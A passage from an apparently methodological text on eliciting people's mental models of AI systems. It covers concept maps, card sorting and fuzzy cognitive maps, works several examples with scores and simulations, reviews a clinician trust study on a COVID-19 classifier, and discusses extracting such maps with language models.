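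People also borrow familiar images for their drawings. A nurse who draws the classifier as a brain may believe that it reasons as people do, or may only be copying the usual picture of AI from magazines. The researcher can find out more by asking what the brain does in her drawing. If she says "nothing, it's just the computer", the researcher should not code the brain as a belief about how the AI thinks. Using a metaphor also doesn't mean that someone is ignorant about AI. One of the Netflix users drew the whole system as people, with a crowd of users, an agent and a boss, although she was studying in a related field and knew something about AI.

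Some borrowed ideas are real beliefs, though. Amazon explains its recommendations by what other customers bought, and many participants applied the same explanation to Netflix. Ngo and colleagues think this made people feel they had little control, because they can't change what other customers buy. An idea like that belongs in the record of a person's mental model because the person draws conclusions from it.

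What people draw depends partly on the prompt. If a researcher asks people to imagine a smart speaker with a body, many will draw a human or a robot, but the idea of a body came from the researcher. Lee and Lee's *"Hey Alexa, Where Are You?"* (2022), a drawing study cited by Sanchez and colleagues, is about how users picture the environments around voice assistants. A person could describe that environment in detail without revealing anything about how she thinks the assistant turns speech into an answer.

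### Concept maps with labeled links

A concept map is a more structured kind of drawing. The researcher starts with a question, such as "What leads the classifier to call a patient diabetic?" The participant writes each relevant concept in its own box, then draws arrows between the boxes and labels each arrow with a verb, so that any two linked concepts form a short sentence. She then reads the sentences aloud and corrects any she does not believe. A practice map on an unrelated subject helps people who have never made a concept map.

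An unlabeled arrow from "glucose" to "diagnosis" could mean that glucose affects the diagnosis, that the nurse enters glucose first, or only that the two are related. A verb on the arrow gives the researcher a proposition to check against the reference model. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that educators have used diagrams in this way to compare students' mental models with those of experts or instructors.

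Some researchers supply the list of concepts, which makes the maps much easier to compare but gives away part of the answer. A nurse who sees "time of request" on the list learns that the classifier may use it. If the list contains only the classifier's actual inputs, she also cannot show that she thinks it uses surnames. A sensible compromise is to let her draw her own map first, then show her the list and have her add to the map with a different pen.

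Conditional rules are difficult to draw. Suppose the nurse thinks the classifier ignores a high reading if the patient has just eaten. She can draw one arrow from "glucose" to "diagnosis" and another from "recent meal" to "diagnosis", but somebody who thinks the two effects add together would draw the same map. To show the condition, she needs an extra box, such as "high reading soon after a meal", or a note beside the arrows.

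Beliefs about what an AI cannot do are easy to miss in a diagram. A user who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore might draw no arrow between the agent and those files, but someone who had never thought about it would also leave the arrow out. The researcher has to ask about missing links or encourage people to draw arrows labelled "cannot read".

### Scoring a map against an expert's account

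*Measures for explainable AI* illustrates scoring with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control. A magnet on the drive shaft lets the control unit detect the shaft's rotation and calculate the car's speed. The unit also controls an electric motor that acts on the accelerator linkage. The system keeps adjusting the engine's speed until it disengages.

According to the paper, this explanation has ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The first two propositions in the table are the paper's own examples, and the other four are reconstructed from the expert's text. The right-hand column is for an invented user who has drawn her own map.

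| Expert's proposition | In the user's map? |
|---|---|
| Magnet is mounted on the drive shaft | No |
| Control unit calculates car speed | Yes |
| Control unit detects drive shaft rotation | No |
| Control unit controls electric motor | Yes |
| Electric motor is connected to accelerator linkage | No |
| Cruise control adjusts engine speed | Yes |

The user has also drawn two links that the expert does not mention: "driver sets target speed" and "cruise control applies the brakes". Her map therefore has five propositions, three of which match the expert's.

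Completeness is the share of the expert's propositions that appear in her map:

completeness = 3 / 6 = 50%

Correctness is the share of her own propositions that are right. If the only test is whether a proposition appears in the expert's account, it comes to 3/5, or 60%. But drivers really do set the target speed, and the expert just left it out. Checked against the car itself, four of her five propositions are right:

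correctness = 4 / 5 = 80%

The claim about brakes is the only real mistake, since the system described here works through the accelerator. (Some newer cruise controls do brake, which is probably how a real user would get the idea.)

Both scores are needed. A man who draws only one of the expert's six propositions, "control unit calculates car speed", is 100% correct but 17% complete, so he needs more information. A woman who draws all six and adds six false ones is 100% complete but 50% correct, so she needs somebody to correct her false beliefs. A missing element lowers completeness, an irrelevant one lowers correctness, and an arrow drawn backwards in place of the right one lowers both.

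The paper suggests calculating the percentage of items in the user's explanation that are also in the expert's, as a sign of how complete the user's mental model is. Taken literally, that percentage measures correctness. To measure completeness, the researcher has to divide the number of shared items by the number of items in the expert's explanation.

Coders have more discretion here than readers might assume from the fractions. The reconstructed propositions contain nine different concepts, but the original count was ten, so the original coders must have split something or counted something else. If the user had written "the computer works out the speed from the wheels", a lenient coder would accept it as "control unit calculates car speed" and a strict one would not. With six propositions, that decision changes completeness by 17 percentage points. Two people should therefore agree beforehand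 on which paraphrases count, then match the propositions independently, as they would code a transcript.

The reconstruction also omits the condition "until it is disengaged". The paper lists "disengage" among its seven relations, but the condition doesn't join two concepts, so it can't be one of the six propositions in the table. A driver who doesn't know when the cruise control switches itself off could still score 100% on both measures, though she is in more danger than a driver who has never heard of the magnet. Researchers should decide in advance which propositions the target users need, and report which of those propositions participants missed as well as the percentages.

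### Comparing directed graphs

Comparing maps by hand becomes tedious when they have many links. In *How Influential Are Mental Models on Interaction Performance?*, Xie, Zhou and Wang (2017) offer a way to calculate how similar two diagrams are. They used it on websites rather than AI, but it works for any diagram with arrows.

They calculate two scores. Directionless similarity compares only the elements that appear:

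directionless similarity = shared elements / (shared elements + elements in only one version)

Directional similarity compares the arrows. The researcher makes a grid for each diagram, with a row and a column for every element, and writes 1 wherever an arrow leads from the row's element to the column's, and 0 elsewhere. A two-way link therefore counts as two arrows. She then compares the grids cell by cell:

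directional similarity = shared arrows / (shared arrows + arrows in only one diagram)

In their worked example, two diagrams of a website contain the same 13 elements, so the directionless similarity, which compares only the elements, is 1. The diagrams share 24 arrows, but another 42 appear in only one of them, so the directional similarity is 24/66, or about 0.36.

A single similarity score, unlike two separate scores, does not distinguish missing arrows from false ones. In this example, all 24 arrows of the sparser diagram also appear in the denser one. If the denser diagram is the reference model, a user who draws the sparser one has left out 42 arrows and added no false ones. If the sparser diagram is the reference model, a user who draws the denser one has left out nothing and added 42 false arrows. The similarity is 0.36 in both cases.

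Xie and colleagues tested the method on 32 students at Chongqing University. Each student used three websites about ancient Chinese inventions, books and historical figures. Every site had 13 elements, connected in a line on one site, a tree on another and a dense net on the third. After eight search tasks on a site, the students sorted cards with its page titles and drew its paths on a whiteboard. The researchers compared the results with the site's real structure. Directional similarity was lowest for the net, while directionless similarity did not differ significantly between sites.

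People whose diagrams had higher directional similarity to the site's real structure took longer and clicked more, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The most likely reason is that a net offers many shortcuts, so people can find things quickly on a site whose structure they could not draw. Within each site, the scores had almost no relation to performance, except that in the net, higher directional similarity again went with longer times.

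Xie and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that path diagrams elicit mental models more effectively than card sorting, although they conclude that it does. They base this on the finding that only the diagram scores were related to performance, but that relation ran in the wrong direction. The comparison was also unfair to card sorting, because the directionless score ignores how people group the cards and had little room to vary when the researchers supplied them. The worked example gives a good reason to record arrows, but the experiment doesn't show that a more accurate diagram makes somebody a better user. Other research has also found that people who draw good diagrams don't always make good predictions.

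### Sorting and arranging cards

In an ordinary card sort, the researcher writes one concept on each card and the participant sorts the cards into piles. In a closed sort the researcher chooses the piles and their names, and in an open sort the participant does. The researcher calculates the similarity of each pair of cards as the share of participants who put them in the same pile. If 12 of 20 nurses put "glucose" and "time of request" together, the pair gets a similarity of 0.6.

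Card sorting is quick even with many concepts, whereas rating the similarity of every pair of 35 cards would take 595 judgments. But piles don't show how the concepts are related, as the labelled arrows in a concept map do. Nurses might put glucose and time together because both affect the diagnosis, or because both appear at the top of the screen. For this reason, *Measures for explainable AI* warns that card sorting can produce sparse data about concepts, events and processes.

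*Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?* (2025) compared sorts of a full set of cards with sorts in which each person got a random 60% of them. Both gave similar results for how closely cards were related, but the themes of the categories could differ. The smaller sets also produced more variable data, so the study recommends 25 to 35 participants for them. How people sorted was related to their personality traits and to cognitive reflection, the tendency to think past a first intuitive answer. Two people who understand a system in much the same way may therefore sort the cards differently.

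Kunkel, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Group-Specific Mental Models of Recommender Systems*, adapted card sorting to show a process. They recruited 170 people online and asked each to choose a familiar recommender system from a list of eight, including those of Netflix, YouTube and Spotify. Participants then dragged cards into up to seven numbered steps to show how the system works, using as many cards as they liked.

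*Mental Models, Explanations, Visualizations* (Kunkel, 2023), a dissertation that reprints the study, describes the 35 cards. Sixteen named typical actions of a recommender system, such as "Recording my mouse clicks". Twelve were distractors, such as "Employees suggest items to me", which allowed people to express misconceptions. Four had only a question mark, for steps at which people thought something happened but didn't know what. Three were blank, for people to write on.

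To find groups of people with similar models, the researchers calculated a distance between every two participants:

distance = 0.7 × difference in steps + 0.3 × difference in number of cards

The researchers scored how similarly each pair of people had arranged their cards. The first part of the score measures how many steps apart the two people placed each card they both used, and the second compares how many cards each person used. The researchers chose the weights themselves, giving the first part more weight because they considered order more important. A computer then repeatedly merged the most similar people into groups.

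This produced three groups. The largest, with 79 people, arranged the cards roughly in the order in which a recommender system works, from collecting data to presenting recommendations. Another 66 people used few cards and grouped related ideas, such as everything about the user's profile. The remaining 25 arranged the cards in no clear order and tended to describe the system as more humanlike. The first group rated their system as more transparent than the second group did (4.09 versus 3.76 on a five-point scale). These ratings measure only perceived transparency, because the researchers had no access to the real workings of Netflix or Spotify and couldn't check participants' answers against them.

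The groups are less well defined than their names suggest. The silhouette index, which measures how well groups hold together and stand apart, was only 0.237 on a scale from −1 to 1. People were on average roughly a quarter closer to their own group than to the next nearest one. The distance formula also puts two people at a distance of zero even if they have only one card in common, as long as they place it in the same step and use the same number of cards. The groups differ clearly in the number of cards used, with averages of about 9, 17 and 32. Someone who uses 32 of 35 cards may have an elaborate mental model, but may also have thought that the task was to use them all. People in the group that used the most cards were the least satisfied with how well their arrangement expressed their ideas.

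The largest group is weak evidence for the four steps from the Netflix interviews, because the researchers had written the action cards around those steps and then asked people to put them in order. The 66 people who grouped cards by topic are more interesting, because they did so despite a format that encouraged a sequence.

The distractors show how hard it is to tell whether people already held a belief or got it from a card. On average, people used about one distractor for every four action cards. Some may already have thought that employees pick their videos, while others may have found the idea plausible when they read it on the card. The blank cards give little help in telling these apart, since they made up only 2.3% of the cards used and most repeated something already on offer. Kunkel and his colleagues suspect that some participants did not read or fully understand all the cards,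 and they recommend using at most 35. A short free-text question before the sort would have shown which ideas people already had.

The question-mark cards were a good idea but did not work very well. People rarely used them, although the ten Netflix users in the earlier study had many doubts. One of them quoted the score beside a film as "91% match – whatever that means". Dragging a plausible card into place is probably easier than admitting to not knowing. A question mark also stands for an unknown action, so it cannot show that someone is only half sure of a card they have used. Asking how sure people are of each card or link would probably record more of their doubt. On a diagram, they could use dashed lines for links they are guessing at.

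Numbered steps also cannot show things that happen at the same time or feed back into each other. Some of the Netflix users worried about getting trapped in a "filter bubble", where Netflix shows them certain films, they watch those, and it then shows them more of the same. A list of seven steps cannot express this loop, but a diagram can show it with one arrow back to the start.

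## Fuzzy cognitive maps: weighted causal links that can be simulated

A Netflix user can draw a filter bubble as a loop of arrows, but the drawing doesn't show how strong each influence is or what happens as the loop repeats. A fuzzy cognitive map (FCM) can show both, because its links are weighted and a computer can simulate it. The result depends on the user's beliefs and also on several technical settings that she didn't choose.

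### From cognitive maps to fuzzy ones

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used cognitive maps in a 1976 book on how political elites make decisions. His maps joined concepts with arrows marked plus or minus, depending on whether one concept raised or lowered the other. Signs alone often leave the overall effect unclear. Suppose a nurse thinks a more detailed explanation helps her understand the classifier, which raises her trust, but also slows her down, which lowers it. A map with only signs doesn't show whether more detail would raise or lower her trust overall.

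The engineer Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive maps (FCMs) in 1986 and gave each causal link a strength as well as a sign. The word "fuzzy" refers to these degrees of influence, not to how sure the person is. Somebody can be quite certain that an influence is weak, and an FCM has no separate place to record doubt.

According to *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026), Kosko drew his first published map, of the main factors in Middle East peace, after reading a 1982 newspaper column by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. He worked from the text rather than an interview, so the map combined Kissinger's beliefs with Kosko's reading of them. Researchers who now have language models read texts for them face the same difficulty in separating the writer's beliefs from the reader's interpretation.

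### Drawing up a map

The researcher and the participant start by choosing the concepts. Each concept has to be something that can increase or decrease, such as "accuracy of the explanation". "The hospital" would not work, because the participant could not say what effect an increase in it would have.

The participant then considers the concepts in pairs and says whether an increase in one would raise, lower or not affect the other, and whether the effect would be small or large. Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model*, had doctors choose from five phrases, ranging from "inversely high" to "directly high". A doctor who chose "directly low" for the link from detail to understandability meant that more detail would help her understand the explanation slightly better.

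Next, the researcher turns the phrases into numbers. In fuzzy logic, each phrase covers a range of numbers, some of which fit it better than others. "Directly low" covers 0 to 1 and fits 0.5 best. "Directly high" covers 0.5 to 1 and fits 1 best. The 2023 report used the best-fitting numbers as weights: -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Another common method takes the balance point of the range, which would turn "directly high" into about 0.83. Either way, the participant has only five answers to choose from, so the third decimal place in a final score means little.

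Finally, every concept needs a starting value for how strongly it is present. In the 2023 report, these values were the doctors' ratings of the explanations, from 0 for "I disagree strongly" to 1 for "I agree strongly".

This is a lot of work for the participant. Each pair of concepts needs a judgment in both directions, so eight concepts require 56 judgments and twenty require 380. Asking people to draw only the links they believe in is quicker, but a missing link then has the same ambiguity as in an unweighted diagram.

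### Running the map

Suppose a nurse somewhat agrees that the classifier's explanations are understandable (0.75) and somewhat disagrees that they are accurate (0.25). Her trust starts at 0, meaning neither trust nor distrust. She thinks understandability raises her trust a little (0.5) and accuracy raises it a lot (1).

At each step, the computer updates every concept with one rule:

C_i(k) = f( C_i(k−1) + Σ_j C_j(k−1) × w_ji )

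C_i(k) is the value of concept i at step k, and w_ji is the weight of the link from concept j to concept i. The computer takes the concept's previous value and adds the previous value of each concept that influences it, multiplied by the weight of the link. It then puts the total through f, a squashing function that keeps the result within bounds. In this example f is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which turns any number into one between -1 and 1. After the first step:

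trust = tanh(0 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) = tanh(0.625) = 0.555

Understandability and accuracy change too. Nothing influences them, so the computer only squashes their old values, to 0.635 and 0.245. It uses these in the second step:

trust = tanh(0.555 + 0.635 × 0.5 + 0.245 × 1) = 0.807

After the third step, trust is 0.869. The nurse's map leads to strong trust, even though she doubts that the explanations are accurate, because neither of her two links can lower trust.

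Another nurse might give the same ratings but say that accuracy strongly lowers her trust. Some clinicians have drawn links like this, though it sounds counterintuitive. She may mean that the more closely she can follow the classifier's logic, the lower her opinion of it. With a weight of -1 on that link, trust goes to 0.124, then 0.195, then 0.231.

### Where a map ends up

*Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026) describes three things that can happen if the computer keeps updating the map. The map reaches a fixed point if its values stop changing. It enters a limit cycle if it repeats the same K states forever, so that C(k+K) = C(k). It behaves chaotically if it neither settles nor repeats.

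A map with only two concepts can produce a limit cycle. Suppose a nurse thinks that trusting the AI makes her rely on it and so notice more of its mistakes (weight 1), and that noticing mistakes lowers her trust (weight -1). If trust starts at 1 and noticing mistakes at 0, the rule above soon produces a cycle that repeats every eight steps. Trust is 0.89 at step 32 and -0.89 at step 36. If the map is right, her trust goes up and down, so a researcher should report the cycle instead of a single value from it.

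*Short-term Cognitive Networks, Flexible Reasoning and Nonsynaptic Learning* (2018) notes that a fixed point is desirable for drawing conclusions from a map but a problem for forecasting values that rise and fall. Since computers can't run a map forever, researchers usually set a maximum number of steps.

### Settings that change the answer

The first nurse's trust peaks at 0.876 in the fourth step and then falls, although nothing about the classifier has changed. Tanh always brings a positive number closer to 0. Understandability and accuracy have no incoming links to keep them up, so they fade, and trust eventually fades with them. Trust falls toward a fixed point of 0, but so slowly that a researcher could easily think it had already settled at a higher value. It is still 0.778 at step 35 and about 0.52 after a thousand steps.

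The second nurse's result changes more. Her simulated trust is positive until step 12, turns negative at step 13, and reaches about -0.53 at step 35. The 2023 report counts values above 0.5 as trust and values below -0.5 as distrust, so she comes out as mildly positive or distrustful depending on when the simulation stops.

Her verdict reverses because large values fade faster than small ones. Understandability starts at three times the value of accuracy, but by step 35 understandability has dropped to 0.20 and accuracy to 0.16. The values are then so close that the stronger link determines the verdict. The final score therefore reflects mostly the weights she gave and hardly at all how she rated the explanations. If the concepts also influence each other, they may keep each other's values from fading, so this problem will be worse in some maps than in others.

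The choice of squashing function also affects the result. A common alternative is the sigmoid, f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which gives values between 0 and 1 and so can't represent distrust as a negative score on the same scale. With the sigmoid, both qualities in this example settle at 0.66 whatever ratings the nurses gave. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) describes this problem, which occurs when a map has a single fixed point and therefore produces the same result from any starting values. Its remedy is to mix the starting values back in at every step.

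The 2023 report on the doctors also gives a slightly different rule that leaves out each concept's own previous value. With that rule, both qualities drop to 0 immediately, and trust does so one step later.

| Setting | Trust if accuracy raises it | Trust if accuracy lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, stop at step 3 | 0.869 | 0.231 |
| Tanh, stop at step 35 | 0.778 | -0.53 |
| Sigmoid, run until it settles | 0.86 | 0.56 |
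| Tanh without the concept's own previous value, step 2 onwards | 0 | 0 |

All four rows use exactly the same answers from the nurses.

No choice of function is safe in every case. According to *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021), functions that only switch concepts on or off can't express quantities, while smooth ones such as the sigmoid tend to work better but can lead to chaos. *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) reports that a shallow sigmoid guarantees a single fixed point and a steep one allows several, and that the steepness separating the two cases falls towards 0 as the map grows. A researcher studying a user's beliefs should run the map with several reasonable settings and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them. In this example, the only such conclusion is that the second nurse never trusts the classifier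 more than the first does.

### Fifteen clinicians and a COVID-19 classifier

Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and Quantifying Perceived Trust in Interpretable Clinical Decision Support*, extended the 2023 work to 15 health professionals, whom they recruited through personal contacts. The group included general practitioners, specialists and senior medical students. Ten were in Iran, two in Italy, and one each in Canada, Australia and the UK.

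The AI was a classifier called RIPPER, which learns if-then rules from data. The researchers trained and tested it on the blood results of 8,781 hospital patients, 320 of whom had COVID-19. It produced three rules. One of them requires enough red blood cells, a high level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, few white blood cells and a minimum amount of haemoglobin per cell. The classifier labels a patient positive if they meet every condition of at least one rule, and negative otherwise. It was right about 98% of test patients, only slightly better than the roughly 96% it would have got right by labelling everybody negative. It missed more than a third of the patients with COVID-19.

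Each clinician assessed four patients twice. First they saw only the blood results and answered "positive", "negative" or "not possible to diagnose". Then they saw the classifier's advice and its rules, and answered again. The researchers had chosen two patients whom the classifier got right and two whom it got wrong.

The advice had some influence. Six clinicians switched to the classifier's answer in the first case, four in the second and six in the fourth, with no clear change in the third. The 2023 report lists what seem to be the same four patients, and its fourth patient had COVID-19 although the classifier's answer was negative. If the cases are in the same order, six clinicians switched to the classifier's wrong answer.

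The clinicians next rated the explanations on seven qualities: understandability, sufficient detail, completeness, satisfaction, accuracy, usability and functionality. They found the rules understandable and easy to use but not complete or accurate enough. These seven ratings became the starting values of an FCM with trust as the eighth concept. Each clinician then used the five phrases to describe how the eight concepts influenced each other. The researchers ran each map with tanh, increasing the number of steps to 35, by which point every concept had either settled or begun to behave chaotically. If a concept was chaotic, its final value depended on the step at which the run stopped.

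The scores ranged from -0.78 to almost 1. Eight of the clinicians scored above 0.5, which counts as trust, and two scored below -0.5. Six scored above 0.98. Squashing functions commonly produce such scores when positive links reinforce each other, so the difference between 0.994 and 0.9999 probably doesn't reflect a difference between the clinicians.

One clinician saw no link between any quality and trust. The 2023 report, which appears to include the same person, gives a score of 0 and concludes that this doctor ignored the AI. The later study calls the score "unknown" and excludes it, which is more sensible because a trust concept that starts at 0 and has no incoming links will stay at 0. Another clinician scored 0 because positive and negative influences cancelled out, and the researchers kept that map as a sign of neutrality. A score of 0 can therefore mean mixed feelings or a map with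 nothing to compute, and telling them apart requires checking the links.

### Do the trust scores match what the clinicians did?

To check the scores, the researchers compared them with the clinicians' diagnoses. They used a "degree of agreement":

degree of agreement = I(AI's advice, diagnosis after seeing it) / I(true status, diagnosis before)

I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much you learn about one variable by knowing another. With two positive and two negative patients, it can't exceed 1 bit. The researchers interpret a ratio above 1 as reliance on the classifier and a ratio below 1 as reliance on the clinician's own expertise.

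The measure is peculiar because a clinician who always did the opposite of what the classifier advised would get the highest possible mutual information, since the advice would perfectly predict the diagnosis. The ratio, which is based on only four patients, also rises if a clinician's unaided diagnoses were poor, however much attention they paid to the AI.

Eleven of the 14 usable maps matched the degree of agreement, meaning that high trust went with a ratio above 1 and low or neutral trust with a ratio below 1. Chance would produce a match about half the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.57, which is decent for a pilot study.

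The paper reports a correlation of 0.685 between the two measures, but the scores in its table give 0.60. With 14 people, a correlation of 0.60 means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.86. This suggests that the maps capture something related to how the clinicians used the AI, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

Some of the ratios themselves look wrong. The 2023 report prints the raw diagnoses of four doctors who appear to be the first four clinicians in the later study, since their trust scores are almost identical. Applying the formula to the first three gives quite different results:

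| Clinician | Trust score | Published degree of agreement | Recalculated from the raw diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Second | -0.76 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0 |

The second clinician is the easiest to check because, after seeing the AI's advice, this doctor answered "not possible to diagnose" for all four patients. Since the answer never varied, its mutual information with the advice must be 0. Perhaps the researchers adjusted the counts because there were so few cases. The corrected ratios stay on the same side of 1, so the number of matches would not change, but the correlation would. Until somebody recalculates the correlation from all 15 sets of diagnoses, it is better not to rely on either figure.

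The three mismatches are more instructive than the correlation. Two clinicians had trust scores above 0.98 but seemed to rely on their own expertise, and one had a score of -0.46 but seemed to rely on the AI. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues suggest that the maps may have recorded these people's mental models inaccurately. The raw diagnoses offer another explanation for the study's third clinician, who had one of the two high scores. This doctor misdiagnosed one patient when working alone, corrected the mistake after seeing the classifier's advice, and overruled the classifier on both patients it got wrong. All four final diagnoses were right. People can trust an AI highly and still disagree with it when it is wrong, so the map may have been accurate and the comparison too crude.

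Asking the clinicians directly how much they trusted the classifier would also have been easy. If that single question predicted their behaviour as well as the map did, with its 56 judgments and 35 rounds of arithmetic, the map would be a poor way to measure trust, though it might still show where the trust came from.

### A map of trust is not a map of the AI

None of these maps contains lactate dehydrogenase, white blood cells or any other input to the classifier. A doctor who believed that RIPPER examined chest X-rays could produce the same map as a colleague who understood its rules. The maps show how the clinicians think their trust arises, but they can't reveal missing, irrelevant or wrongly related elements in the clinicians' mental models of the AI.

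The researchers also supplied every concept. A doctor might trust the classifier because her hospital bought it, or distrust it because a colleague had a bad experience with it, but she can't give these reasons through the seven satisfaction items. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues recognise that their scale doesn't cover every aspect of trust, and plan to let participants name the concepts in future.

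An FCM can describe an AI if its concepts are the AI's inputs and outputs. One example is the nurse's map of the diabetes classifier in the opening section, which has arrows from "recent meal" to "blood glucose" and from there to "classified as diabetic". A researcher could change the classifier's inputs one at a time and compare the effects with the map's signs and weights.

RIPPER's rules would be hard to represent in such a map. Each rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so the rule above has no effect on a patient who meets only three of its four conditions. An FCM adds influences together, so a doctor who draws one arrow from each blood value to the diagnosis has drawn a different kind of system, even if she knows the rules by heart. She could add a concept for "all four conditions are true" that the computer activates only when they are, but few people would think of this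 without help. A researcher who compared the simpler map with the reference model would mistake a limit of the format for a false belief.

### Do maps predict behaviour?

If an FCM represents how somebody thinks, it should be related to what that person does. *From Model to Behavior* (Moore, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Portland State University, describes itself as the first experimental step towards testing this. It considers two theories of how people use mental models, one that they run simulations in their heads and the other that they respond to cues. Moore derived signs of each from the structure of individual maps, compared these with the same people's answers to a survey about behaviour, and found no connection.

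This result suggests that even a carefully drawn map may not predict its owner's decisions. Moore attributes it partly to the difficulty of collecting good maps from individuals, so the theories may have failed or the maps may have been poor. She also tested the maps' structure, which may be a weaker clue to behaviour than their content.

The clinician study tested the maps more directly by running each one and comparing its output with the person's diagnoses. Its findings were more encouraging but much less certain. One study looked at how people's maps were built and the other at what the maps implied about a particular decision, so the two don't really contradict each other.

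A stronger test would be to predict a user's reaction before observing it. A researcher could run a nurse's map with the explanations' accuracy lowered, record whether her trust should rise or fall, and then show her a classifier whose explanations really are less accurate. A correct prediction would show that the map is useful, but a map that predicts wrongly might still be a fair record of her beliefs, because she may never have worked out what they imply together.

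### Merging the maps of several people

A designer usually wants to know about a group of users. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues had the same thought in 2023 and planned to combine their doctors' maps into one. The standard method is a weighted average:

E = v_1 E_1 + v_2 E_2 + … + v_m E_m

Each E is a grid of one person's link weights, and the v's are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and decide how much each person counts. If somebody left out a concept that another person included, the researcher adds it to the first person's grid with zeros for all its links. With two nurses who count equally, the result looks like this:

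| Link | First nurse | Second nurse | Merged map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent meal → blood glucose | 0.6 | Not drawn | 0.3 |
| Blood glucose → classified as diabetic | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Surname → classified as diabetic | Not drawn | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Age → classified as diabetic | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |

Averaging is convenient because combining several FCMs always produces another FCM that a computer can run. But it treats the second nurse's silence about meals as a belief that meals have no effect. The last row shows a worse problem, because the nurses hold opposite views about age and the merged map shows no link. A designer who read the map would conclude that nobody needs an explanation of what age does, even though at least one of the nurses is wrong about it.

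A merged map can also behave unlike any of its source maps. Adigun and colleagues made seven artificial experts by randomly altering a published map of the causes of stroke. One expert's map had a single fixed point and another had a three-step cycle, but the equally weighted mixture had two fixed points and two limit cycles. Adigun and colleagues also propose giving more weight to experts whose conclusions differ most from the group's, reasoning that these experts add the most information. In one test, an expert who started with half the total weight ended with 8% to 13%, depending on the question.

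That may be a good way to pool medical knowledge, which is the goal, but it would be a strange way to describe users, because the person with the oddest beliefs would count most. The experts were also artificial, so the tests don't show how well the method handles real disagreements.

The clinicians' trust scores show how averaging can mislead. Their mean is 0.39, but nobody scored between 0.21 and 0.58. Researchers studying a target user group would do better to report how many people drew each link, how widely the weights varied, and whether the maps fall into clusters.

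### Having a language model draw the map

Eliciting maps takes so long that researchers have started using language models to extract them from text. For example, a researcher could interview a nurse about a classifier and have a language model turn the transcript into a map of how the nurse thinks it works.

*The Agentic Leash* describes a three-step procedure. First, the language model lists every noun and noun phrase in the text. It then keeps those that can increase or decrease and that are causally connected to another item on the list. Finally, it looks for a verb connecting each pair of remaining concepts, chooses a weight to suit the verb, and quotes the supporting passage. Panda and colleagues found that language models given no such instructions often confused positive with negative influences and could invent links.

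The researchers tried the procedure on an essay about AI by Kissinger and two co-authors. For one paragraph, on AI hallucinations and misinformation, they also had a person draw a map. The person's map had four concepts and five links, and the language model's had five concepts and six links. When the researchers simulated both maps, the four shared concepts went through the same two-step cycle. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one reader and one paragraph.

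Two language models disagreed a good deal about which concepts the whole essay contained. Using the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 and GPT-4.1 found 20. Together they found 24 different concepts, so they shared only 11. Their similarity is therefore 11/24, or 0.46, by the directionless measure that Xie and colleagues used to compare diagrams. Both models are well behind the best ones now, and newer models may agree more closely. Agreement wouldn't prove that they had found the author's beliefs, though, because two models with similar training can make the same mistake.

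Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2025), in *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent*, started with a finished map, had Gemini describe it in words, and then had it rebuild the map from the description. Because they knew the original, they could count what was lost. Their largest map had 180 links between 14 symptoms and causes of depression. Gemini recovered 178 links from a stiff, exhaustive description, but only 89 after it rewrote the description to sound more natural.

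Most of the strong links survived, but many weak ones were lost. Three concepts also turned into their opposites. For example, "loss of appetite" became "appetite", and its links changed sign to match. The new map meant much the same as the old one, but a simple comparison of weights would have counted these links as serious errors. Reversing their signs cut the measured error almost in half.

People speak in natural sentences, so an extracted map will probably miss many of the weaker influences that a nurse believes in. But the depression map was an extreme test because nearly every concept influenced every other one. A sparser map of coeliac disease lost only two of its 28 links. A language model wrote all the descriptions, and a real nurse would leave out different things, including whatever she considered too obvious to mention.

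A map extracted from text can be checked independently if the writers also left other evidence of what they thought. Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, had a language model build a map from TripAdvisor hotel reviews and tested whether the map's predicted satisfaction was associated with the reviewers' star ratings. The ratings were a good choice because the language model did not have to infer them. Still, a map built from many reviews describes a pattern across guests, which may not be any single guest's mental model. A similar check for the nurse would compare her extracted map with her predictions about new patients.

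A map of someone's beliefs can also reflect the beliefs of whoever draws it. Kosko's first map, for example, showed Kissinger's beliefs as Kosko understood them. When a language model maps an interview about the diabetes classifier, it may add links from its training. If the nurse mentions glucose and meals together, the language model may draw an arrow between them because meals raise blood sugar, even if she never said so. A human coder can do this too, but a language model was trained on far more text about diabetes than most coders have read, so its additions will look very plausible. They will also tend to be correct, which makes the nurse seem better informed than she is.

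Requiring a quotation for every link lets researchers check whether the speaker's words support it. They can also test the procedure on invented transcripts in which a speaker states false beliefs, such as that the classifier uses surnames or that a recent meal lowers blood sugar. If the extracted map omits or corrects these beliefs, it partly reflects the language model rather than the speaker. Running the extraction several times would show which links appear only in some runs. The nurse can then check the remaining links, with the quotations shown beside them.

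## Testing a mental model by asking users to predict the AI

A prediction task suits people like the boy who could predict a wheel of fortune but couldn't describe its pattern. It also produces a score, which makes it easy to compare two explanations or two groups of users. It is much harder to infer from the score what someone believes.

### Running the task

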